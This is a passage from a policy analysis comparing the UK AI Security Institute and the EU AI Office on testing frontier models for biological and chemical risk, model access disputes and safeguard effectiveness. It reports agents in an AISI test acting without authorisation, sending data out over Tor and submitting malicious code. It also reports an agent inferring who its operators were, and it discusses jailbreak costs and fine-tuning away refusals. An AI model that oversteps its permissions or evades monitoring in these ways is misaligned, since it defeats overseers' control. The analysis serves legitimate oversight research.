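AISI uses contractors too. In its notice *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, the science department (DSIT) advertised for a supplier to develop AISI's chemistry and biology tests. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for buying tests of dangerous capabilities from outside. The contract began in October 2024 and was due to end the following March. Both governments therefore depend partly on a small group of outside specialists, but only AISI also has a large technical staff who can examine the tests it buys.

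### How the two compare

AISI almost certainly knows more today than the AI Office about what particular models can do in biology and chemistry. It has tested models since 2023, checked some of the models' instructions in a laboratory and studied how people use them. The Commission's contractors started work in 2026. Until they have tested models thoroughly, the AI Office has to rely mainly on what developers choose to measure.

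According to The Indian Express, AISI receives no information about how companies train their leading models, whereas the Commission can demand technical documentation that covers training. That documentation could help explain a model's results on biology tests. For example, a tester who knew that a developer had removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data would look for ways the model might recover the missing knowledge.

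Neither regime can run a full laboratory trial on every new model before release. The practical work alone took eight weeks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, while the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough testing time for most risks. Recruiting 150 novices and waiting for their cells to grow would take so long that the developer would probably release the model first. Both governments will therefore keep using quick tests, and they need occasional long trials to check what the results of those tests mean. AISI has already done some of this work, and the Commission has a contract under which it could start.

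AISI's tests are also more independent than a Model Report, because AISI chooses the questions and decides what counts as success. AISI depends on developers for access, so it might soften how it words a finding, but a developer can't easily affect whether a protocol works in a laboratory. The Commission's contractors could give the AI Office similar independence.

Models are easier to compare when the same people give each one the same test. AISI has done this for years, which allowed it to report that models first beat biology experts in early 2024. Two Model Reports may describe different tests, with different experts and different thresholds for a dangerous score. The FAR.AI team's standard procedure should help, as should keeping the Commission's new tests private. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two published tests online, and such questions could also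 end up in a model's training data.

The EU has broader coverage, because its duties also apply to developers that have no agreement with AISI. AISI has tested more than 30 systems but doesn't name them in its results, so outsiders can't tell which developers are missing. Even if AISI knows a great deal about some companies' models, it could still be unaware of what another company's model can do. The Commission's information will also be incomplete until the grace period for older models ends in August 2027.

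The public has learned more from AISI than from the Commission, though not enough to check AISI's conclusions. The Commission has good reason to keep its biology tests secret, but it could say how many it has run without telling an attacker anything. For now, the easiest evidence to check comes from independent researchers, who published their methods, group sizes and failures.

### What disclosure would settle it

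AISI could make its novice study far more useful by publishing the size of each group and the success rate without AI, neither of which would help anyone make a virus. It could also list the models it has tested for chemical and biological capabilities, with the test dates, even if it kept the individual scores private. Parliament would then know whether AISI had tested a new model before release, after release or not at all.

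The Commission could publish totals without naming companies. The most useful would be how many Model Reports it has received, how many contained an uplift study, and how many contained an external evaluation of biological or chemical risk. It could also say whether the FAR.AI team has tested any models yet and, if so, whether the team used the public versions or ones with fewer safeguards.

These figures would show how much each regime examines, but not which one finds more. To establish that, someone with the right clearance would have to compare what AISI and the AI Office know about the same model. Suppose both had examined Linden, the imaginary model with strong biological capabilities. If AISI had found that Linden could guide a novice past a difficult step and the developer's Model Report didn't mention it, that would be strong evidence for government testing. If the Model Report contained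 a worrying internal study that the developer had never shown AISI, the case for legal duties would be stronger. Ministers would learn more from a comparison of five or six real models than from what either government has published so far, and the reviewers could report how often each side had missed something without revealing what.

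## Who gets access to unreleased models, and who can withhold it

Neither Britain nor the EU can test how a model answers questions about pathogens without access to the model. In 2026, AISI received early access to some of the most capable models but did not receive it for at least one. The European Commission spent that spring in talks about a model it had no power to demand.

Most of these disputes were about hacking, but they also affect testing for biological and chemical risk. The same model has all these abilities, so a tester who is refused a model over its hacking abilities can't test its biological or chemical ones either.

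### April to June

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

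By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier describing "good exchanges". When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question, so Anthropic may never have refused it.

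OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Commission welcomed the offer but hadn't decided who would use the model. Regnier mentioned the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission department responsible for digital policy.

Britain's advantage in the spring is not clear evidence that voluntary testing works better than legal obligations, because the Commission could not enforce those obligations until August. In the spring, Britain and the EU both depended on developers' goodwill, which AISI had spent two and a half years earning.

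In June the American government showed that it could cut off a model everywhere. A minister confirmed in a House of Lords debate, published by Westminster Brief, that AISI had tested Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company or lived in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

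Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* links the order to reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and accessed their full hacking abilities. The Commerce Department used export-control law, treating access to a model as a kind of export, which Mondaq calls novel. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was returning worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

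It is unclear whether AISI lost access during those weeks, but it had access to Mythos 5 by late July, when the model misbehaved in one of the institute's tests.

The only public allegation in these disputes that bears on weapons also came from the Lords debate. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the two models' safeguards before release, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have legal power to delay such releases. The minister repeated that AISI had tested both models but neither confirmed nor denied the rest. If the peer was right, AISI had enough access to find the weaknesses but could not make Anthropic delay the release.

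### September and October

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and offered it only to approved partners. AISI did not get it, although similar American bodies did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This wording doesn't guarantee that AISI will see every important model. A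 version numbered 5.1 may be only slightly more capable than version 5, but AISI can't be sure without testing it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

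Access then seems to have improved. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House had changed its mind. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune, he said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access".

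Some of these claims have much better support than others.

| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete; Anthropic's launch announcement | Confirmed |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | De Zoete | Confirmed by AISI |
| The White House asked for American tests to come first | Unnamed American and British officials | Likely, but no named official has confirmed it in these reports |
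| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico, which thought Anthropic appeared to have complied | An inference |
| The White House reversed its position | The Telegraph | Reported, and consistent with Narayan's speech |
| AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | Confirmed by a minister |
| AISI now has Mythos 5.1 | Narayan's speech did not mention it | Unknown |

Narayan's example is about Gemini, which Google makes, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The example doesn't show that either company has resumed sharing models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI's testing resumed after the Trump administration blocked all testers outside the United States. Politico reported only a request that American testers go first.

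Going second could be a minor inconvenience or a serious one for AISI, depending on how long before a model's release its American equivalent finishes testing. AISI still has a month if the American tests end a month before release, but if the company releases the model the day they end, AISI starts at the same time as any attacker. AISI may also have to wait for the American body, which has a much smaller budget.

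The American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra before their release, so either the Americans finished early with those models or the policy was less strict than the official suggested.

### How access can be refused

A developer can withdraw its consent without giving a reason, and its government can make the decision for it. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened with Mythos 5.1. ITPro reported that British officials quoted by the Financial Times suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

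Britain might overcome a company's reluctance with a law, but the US government's objections call for diplomacy. Narayan's government raised AISI's access at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and again at the UN General Assembly in New York. This took a few weeks, far less time than Parliament would need to pass an act. But Britain may have to ask again for the next model, which gives ministers a reason to avoid annoying the US government.

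An earlier agreement between the two governments did not give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to Mythos 5.1. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Later that year, they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. It is unclear how much of that agreement remains in effect.

The US government has a reasonable argument for testing a model first when the model is good at hacking. If the model can find flaws in American systems, officials will want to fix them before anyone else can use it to find them. This argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in a few weeks. Letting British biologists test the model at the same time would do the United States little harm, provided they kept it secure.

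Developers might be able to separate biology tests from hacking tests. Some of the filters that block hacking are distinct enough for developers to switch them off for AISI, so developers could perhaps leave those filters on while giving AISI freer answers about biology. The filters might fail, as many have, and American officials might still object. But this would be better than delaying the biology tests until the hacking tests can go ahead.

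The European Commission can now demand access for an evaluation under Article 92, so a developer that sells a model in Europe can't decline. But this power doesn't give the Commission enough people to run the tests or a safe place to run them. If the American government again treated access to a model as an export, a developer might also need an American licence to comply with a European demand. If the developer didn't comply, the Commission could fine it or take the model off the European market, but would still not know what the model could do.

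Even so, the EU has more leverage than Britain because its market is larger. A company at risk of losing access to that market might press Washington for the licence.

### Models the AI Act may not cover

The Commission's power also depends on whether the AI Act applies to the model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the EU market. Under Recital 97, those duties should not apply to a model a company uses only for internal work that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create duties.

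If the company behind Linden, the imaginary model with strong biological abilities, kept it in its California offices to help its own scientists plan experiments, the Act probably wouldn't apply. A disloyal employee could still misuse Linden, or a thief could steal it. If someone in Europe were harmed, the Commission could argue that the use had affected people's rights after all, but it would be too late to prevent that harm.

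Suppose the company offers Linden only to American hospitals and laboratories, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. If nobody in the EU can use Linden, the company has probably not placed it on the EU market.

The AI Office may have a way round this, because the Commission treats all versions a company builds from one large training run as a single model. In the June debate a peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. If a company sold the version with guardrails in Europe and kept the other for Americans, the AI Office could argue that it was entitled to see both. The version with fewer safeguards would be more useful for measuring the model's biological knowledge. The company would presumably reply that it had never offered that version in Europe, and a court might have to decide.

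The Act can apply to a limited release that includes Europeans. It covers models supplied in the course of business, even if the customer pays nothing and there is no public launch. If one German hospital used Linden under a private contract, the Act would probably apply. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to leave Europeans out of its early trials, including hospitals and public health agencies that could use the model to prepare for an outbreak.

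The Commission didn't answer when journalists asked about particular models and whether they were available in the EU, according to etailment, a German trade news site relaying a report by Heise. That makes it harder to tell which models fall outside the Commission's reach.

AISI can test unreleased models because a voluntary agreement can cover any model the developer chooses to share. It tested Mythos Preview, for example, although Anthropic had no plans to release it to the public. If a company kept Linden in California, AISI might learn more about it than the AI Office could. But AISI would need the company's consent, and the company might be least willing to give it if its own tests had produced alarming results.

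### Whether the testers are secure

A developer may have good reason to hesitate before giving a government access to an unreleased model. Testers work with models that have some filters turned off, and they collect methods for defeating the others. In biology, the test results are also sensitive, because a record of correct answers about a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker even without further use of the model.

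In July 2026 AISI lost control of agents it was testing, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), but security staff noticed them only on 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run of the test within an hour of the alert and switched off internal access to the most capable models.

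AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do under realistic conditions, so the agents had not broken out of the test environment. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it didn't review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system monitoring this particular test as it ran.

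In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI found no evidence of real harm, partly because a programmer rejected malicious code that one agent had submitted.

In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an experiment in which it put an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

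A biology test with open internet access could go wrong in a similar way, though neither case involved a biological test or a stolen model. An agent asked to design a plasmid might try to order the DNA, or write to a real scientist under a false name to ask for help. AISI says all its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, so its biological and chemical tests should have been better protected than the one that failed.

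AISI promised tighter controls for its hacking tests as well. Its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and new monitoring will be able to block an agent during a test. They will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI was arranging an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. METR's review will be better evidence, since AISI has so far reported mainly on itself.

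The incident makes Washington's caution about sharing powerful models easier to understand, although the official quoted by Politico gave a different reason. AISI took three days to notice the problem, even though it has been testing models since 2023. The Commission will also need to be able to notice such problems, but its enforcement unit in Brussels is smaller and has far less experience.

The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment. It gave no details. When a journalist asked in May how it would protect any model it received, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

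The Commission could reduce the risk of a model being stolen by testing it on the developer's own computers. But the developer might then see the Commission's questions, including the secret biology tests that its contractors are due to write, and could train its next model to pass them. Running the tests in Brussels would keep the questions more private only if the model ran there too, and the Commission would then have to protect a copy of a very valuable model. Each outside contractor with access would be another possible source of leaks.

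### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence on whether legal duties secure better access than voluntary testing would come from the first evaluation that the Commission carries out against a developer's wishes. The important details would be which version the company provided, how long it took, and whether the US government objected. If the company handed over a version of Linden with few safeguards within two weeks, supporters of legal duties could fairly claim that the law gives the Commission a power AISI lacks. If it provided only the public version and spent a year in court while Linden stayed on sale, AISI's informal methods would look much better. The Commission could publish the dates of its request and the company's response without revealing anything about the biology.

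Britain could provide useful evidence sooner. The government was reticent in January but has since confirmed that AISI tested Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. These are all cases in which AISI got access. A yearly list of the models AISI requested, showing which it did not receive and how many days it had each of the others before release, would let Parliament judge how reliable its access is.

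The next powerful model from Anthropic or OpenAI will also help show whether the interruption in September was temporary. It may have been if AISI receives the model early enough to test its biological capabilities properly before release. If American testers take all the available time, Britain will still have its agreements with the companies but will have lost much of the early warning they were meant to provide.

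## Whether either regime changes what developers do

Testing a model early is only useful if its developer acts on the results. The developer might strengthen the model's safeguards, delay or restrict the release, or change its internal policy for making such decisions. AISI has good evidence that some companies' safeguards have improved, and weaker evidence that it caused the improvement. The Commission has mostly asked questions so far.

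### What AISI's tests changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 trends report, it compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second required a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

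AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Even seven hours offers some protection, because an attacker who spends that long on a company's own servers risks setting off warnings and losing the account, as OpenAI found by the end of its work with AISI.

AISI doesn't name the two systems behind the 40-fold difference or say whether the same company made them, so the difference may partly reflect one developer taking more care than another, rather than one company's progress over six months. AISI also reports that basic jailbreaks that anyone can find work on some very recent systems.

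AISI mostly attributes these differences to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025) draws the same conclusion in *State of Jailbreaks* and adds that unlocking biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards evidently don't improve automatically as models become more capable, so outside pressure could make a difference.

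The companies say AISI's findings led to specific repairs. OpenAI says it responded to some of the dozen or more vulnerability reports it received by fixing the product, and to others by changing how it enforces its usage policy or retraining the classifiers that look for dangerous content. It also used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to measure whether its monitors were improving. Anthropic says the British and American testers challenged its ideas about what evidence it needs, how to monitor a model after release and how quickly to respond to a problem. AISI says its biosecurity work with the two companies has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

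These accounts are good evidence that AISI found real flaws and that the companies repaired them, but they don't show what would have happened without AISI. Other testers might have found the same flaws a few weeks later. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through three other testing campaigns, which took more than 5,000 hours. Anthropic's researchers report over 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer version of its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). No attack in those tests got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

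The American institute, CAISI, worked on the same safeguards. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes the improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of CAISI's research, done in partnership with AISI. Both governments probably deserve some credit, but nobody has published a way to divide it.

The cost of running safeguards may also matter. Anthropic's newer filters need a fortieth of the computing power of the version its researchers used for comparison, and they refuse only 0.05% of real traffic. A company is likely to protect more of its models if the filters are cheap to run and few customers notice them, regardless of who tests the models.

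### Four developers under the same Code

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research group that leads the Commission's CBRN contract, published a comparison of four developers' models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on each model, using several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or chemistry.

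| Developer and model | Signed the Safety and Security chapter? | Named by ministers in July 2026 as giving AISI early access? | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Under $300 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Yes, but not the other two chapters | No | $58 for all subjects tested |

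All four developers had signed the chapter that concerns weapons, so signing can't explain the more than hundredfold difference between them. The chapter requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask xAI how a $58 jailbreak is consistent with that requirement. But FAR.AI published its results four days before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, so they serve better as a starting point for judging enforcement than as proof that it has failed.

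Early access for AISI doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either, judging by Google's result. The two best-protected models came from the companies that have described long projects with AISI on their biological safeguards. AISI probably helped improve those safeguards, but companies that already took safeguards seriously were probably also keener to work with AISI.

The dollar figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and for some models expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It warns that passing its tests doesn't certify a model as secure. The ranking also doesn't measure how good each model is at biology, and a poorly defended model that is bad at it may be less dangerous than a well-defended one that is good at it.

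SecureBio found a different weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covers a test from after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. SecureBio asked the model a mixture of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. Sol responded correctly to 99% of the harmless ones but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

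FAR.AI measured how hard it is to jailbreak a model, while SecureBio measured which requests the model refuses. Sol could be very hard to jailbreak and still answer questions that SecureBio thinks it should refuse. AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards used OpenAI's own definition of biological misuse, so they could help the company enforce its rules without showing whether those rules were strict enough.

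SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on this test change from one day to the next, and presents this as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. A low score may therefore not last, and an improvement soon after contact from AISI or EU regulators could be a coincidence.

The Code may partly explain SecureBio's test before release, since it requires signatories to use external evaluators in most cases. But OpenAI was already using outside testers for biology when the Code came out.

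### Delayed and restricted releases

There is no confirmed public case of a developer postponing a release because of what AISI found about biology or chemistry. In the one case alleged in the Lords, Anthropic went ahead with the release.

In a better-documented case, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. AISI influenced the product but had no power to make OpenAI wait for it to check the final safeguards.

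Developers sometimes hold models back. FAR.AI mentions an unnamed company that delayed a launch until it could strengthen its biological and cyber safeguards. According to Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026), in late 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model and postponed the next stage of training by six weeks. The Russian news site also reports that Amodei has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days after training so that developers can check each new model. Neither Britain nor the EU is known to have required any of these delays.

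Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has suggested that some companies' warnings about their own products may be marketing. But she said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to the Swiss news site cash.ch. She hasn't used the Commission's powers to keep such a system off the market.

In June 2026, an American order made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the clearest example that year of a government restricting a release. The dispute was about hacking, but Anthropic's response shows how quickly a developer obeys a binding order.

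### What the Commission has enforced

The AI Office's enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. In October several outlets, including Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*), reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

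"Investigation" may be too strong a word for this. When ECO asked Virkkunen in November what might happen next, she said that the Commission always requests information first and could also open investigations, which suggests that it had not yet opened one. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission's latest questions to the two companies included how they had corrected their practices after the incidents.

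*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still gathering information in late November. By early December, the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach, order to correct or withdraw a general-purpose model, or fine.

Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims.

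Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a rushed order that a court overturned would not help the AI Office much. It has used the time to open channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and to appoint a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for biological risk, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell the Office that a company ignored a bad test result. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain about its developer, according to Mondaq.

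The AI Office can change a company's behaviour by asking for information, before anyone mentions a fine. If it asks how a developer uses outside evaluators, and the developer has none for biology, the developer has a reason to find one before replying. No company has said publicly that this has happened.

Most of the pressure has also concerned risks other than biological and chemical ones. Virkkunen said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious future danger. If the AI Office follows that order of priority, developers may feel little pressure from it on biology until its contractors have tested some models.

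### Company policies before and after the Code

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced or began preparing their stricter biological safeguards before the EU published the Code in July 2025. Anthropic applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May, under its own policy. Anthropic says that one set of filters blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen, that more powerful filters search for jailbreak attempts afterwards, and that it exempts some users.

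OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, describes safeguards it was already putting in place. In July the company gave ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. It called this a precaution, because it had no definite evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The rating brought extra safeguards with it. OpenAI had concluded that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need to consult the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that also works on biological threats.)

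The EU published the Code that same month, but OpenAI had clearly started preparing earlier. The Code may still have had some influence. Drafting took months and the companies followed it closely, so a developer that knew roughly what to expect had a reason to start early.

OpenAI has since applied the rating more widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes that model as the first in its Instant series to be treated as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's own policy would require this as its models became more capable, so it is little evidence of whether the Code affected what the company did.

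Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the higher threshold. A model can evidently give a capable attacker a great deal of help and still stay below a company's top threshold, depending on how that threshold is worded. The Code leaves the wording to the company.

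In February 2026, while the EU duties were in force, Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Neither regime prevented the change, because AISI has no say over company policy and the Code allows a signatory to revise its Framework if it records the reasons.

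Anthropic must still follow the Code's rules on acceptable risk before it releases a model in Europe, so Europeans may have lost less than headlines suggested when the company withdrew its pledge. Nine months later, in November, it postponed training anyway. A company's written policy is an imperfect guide to what it will do, and this is just as true of policies that become stricter after a regulator gets involved.

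### Other reasons to act

If a company's chatbot helped someone make a nerve agent, the company's reputation would suffer and the victims might sue. The company would struggle to defend itself if it had known about the weakness. Fear of scandal or lawsuits could account for much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have done. But xAI and Google face the same risks, and FAR.AI found their models far easier to jailbreak, so these fears don't seem to affect every company equally.

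American state law makes the effect of either regime harder to isolate. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Virkkunen told ECO that several American states were also investigating the incidents involving escaped agents. A company may well write one framework to satisfy both California and Brussels, in which case outsiders could not tell which government had prompted a particular paragraph.

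Competition pushes the other way. Virkkunen thinks it puts some companies under pressure to release products they haven't tested enough.

The companies' own priorities best explain why the safeguards came before the Code and why four signatories got such different results. This explanation is also consistent with AISI's view that company effort makes most of the difference. AISI seems to have helped willing companies get better at something they had already decided to do, which is an achievement. Improving a company that doesn't much care is harder, and neither regime has yet shown in public that it can.

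### How to isolate each regime's effect

AISI and the companies could start by keeping a shared record of every flaw found in a model's biological and chemical safeguards, including who found it and whether another team found it independently within, say, three months. If AISI found 12 flaws and the developer's own testers found 10 of them soon afterwards, AISI mainly helped by finding them sooner. If the testers found only one, the safeguards would have stayed much weaker without AISI. AISI and the companies could keep the record secret and publish only the totals.

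AISI could also use the fact that it can't test everything at once. It could choose at random whether to begin with a company's chemical or biological safeguards, while a separate team measured both before and after the first round of tests. The estimated effect would be

(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where T is the time an expert needs to defeat the safeguards AISI tested, C is the time for those it hasn't reached yet, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after.

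If the chemical safeguards went from two hours to nine while the untested biological ones went from three to five, the estimate of AISI's effect would be seven hours minus two, or five. The subtraction removes improvements the company was making to both. Some repairs to the chemical safeguards would probably strengthen the biological ones as well, which would make AISI's effect look smaller than it was. Results from one company would also prove very little, so AISI would need to repeat this with several.

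The EU's effect is harder to isolate because the Act covers every company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe. Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code, with the companies that signed would at best show the effect of signing. FAR.AI could repeat its comparison now that the Commission can impose fines, but if xAI and Google caught up, the reason might be enforcement or embarrassment at the first ranking.

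The AI Office could learn more by evaluating some developers' models a few months before others and having the same independent team test all of them throughout. If safeguards improved mainly at the companies it had already evaluated, reputation or American law would not easily explain the difference.

Older models offer another test, because their grace period lasts until August 2027 and many of their developers also sell newer models to which the duties already apply. If a company leaves an older model poorly protected until the summer of 2027 and then strengthens its safeguards just before the deadline, the Act is the most likely reason, since the company's reputation was at stake all along.

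## Open-weight models, biological design tools and DNA synthesis

AISI's published agreements are with American-owned companies that mostly run their best models on their own servers. The AI Act covers more developers, but its duties concerning weapons depend on tests designed for chatbots. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, fit badly into either regime. So do biological AI models, which are specialised models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. Many of these are also open-weight.

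### Models that anyone can download

Suppose the company behind the imaginary model Linden published the model's parameters. Filters are separate programs, so anyone who downloaded Linden could run it without them. Linden's training to refuse requests would come with the download, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo such training at almost no cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

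The company couldn't ban an attacker either, because the attacker wouldn't need an account, and a corrected version wouldn't replace the copies people already had.

The AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence, but not for systemic-risk models. If Linden were released openly, its developer would therefore have the same four duties as if it were hosted. Meeting them would be harder, because an honest developer would have to assume that some users would remove Linden's safeguards. In practice, the developer would have to show that Linden was acceptable without any safeguards.

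After an open-weight model is released, the Commission could order a recall, but the company could only take the files off its website. The company would also be unlikely to learn of any misuse it had to report.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen series. The Act covers these companies too, since a direct download counts as offering a model in the EU. But the Act is harder to enforce against a company with little business in Europe, which has less reason than OpenAI to fear a European fine or ban.

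AISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because it can download the model. It can also remove the safeguards and train the model further, which it often couldn't do with closed models. The White House can't withhold the model from AISI. But AISI gets the model at the same time as everyone else, so it can warn the government about a danger its tests find, but too late to prevent the release.

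In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap on these tasks had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3 that month and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on hacking.

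AISI's blog has no equivalent figure for biology or chemistry, where the gap could be wider or narrower. If the gap were the same, and a closed model were released in January, an open model would match its biological abilities between May and August. Until then, safeguards on the closed model would still be useful, and governments could prepare.

### Why the compute threshold misses biological models

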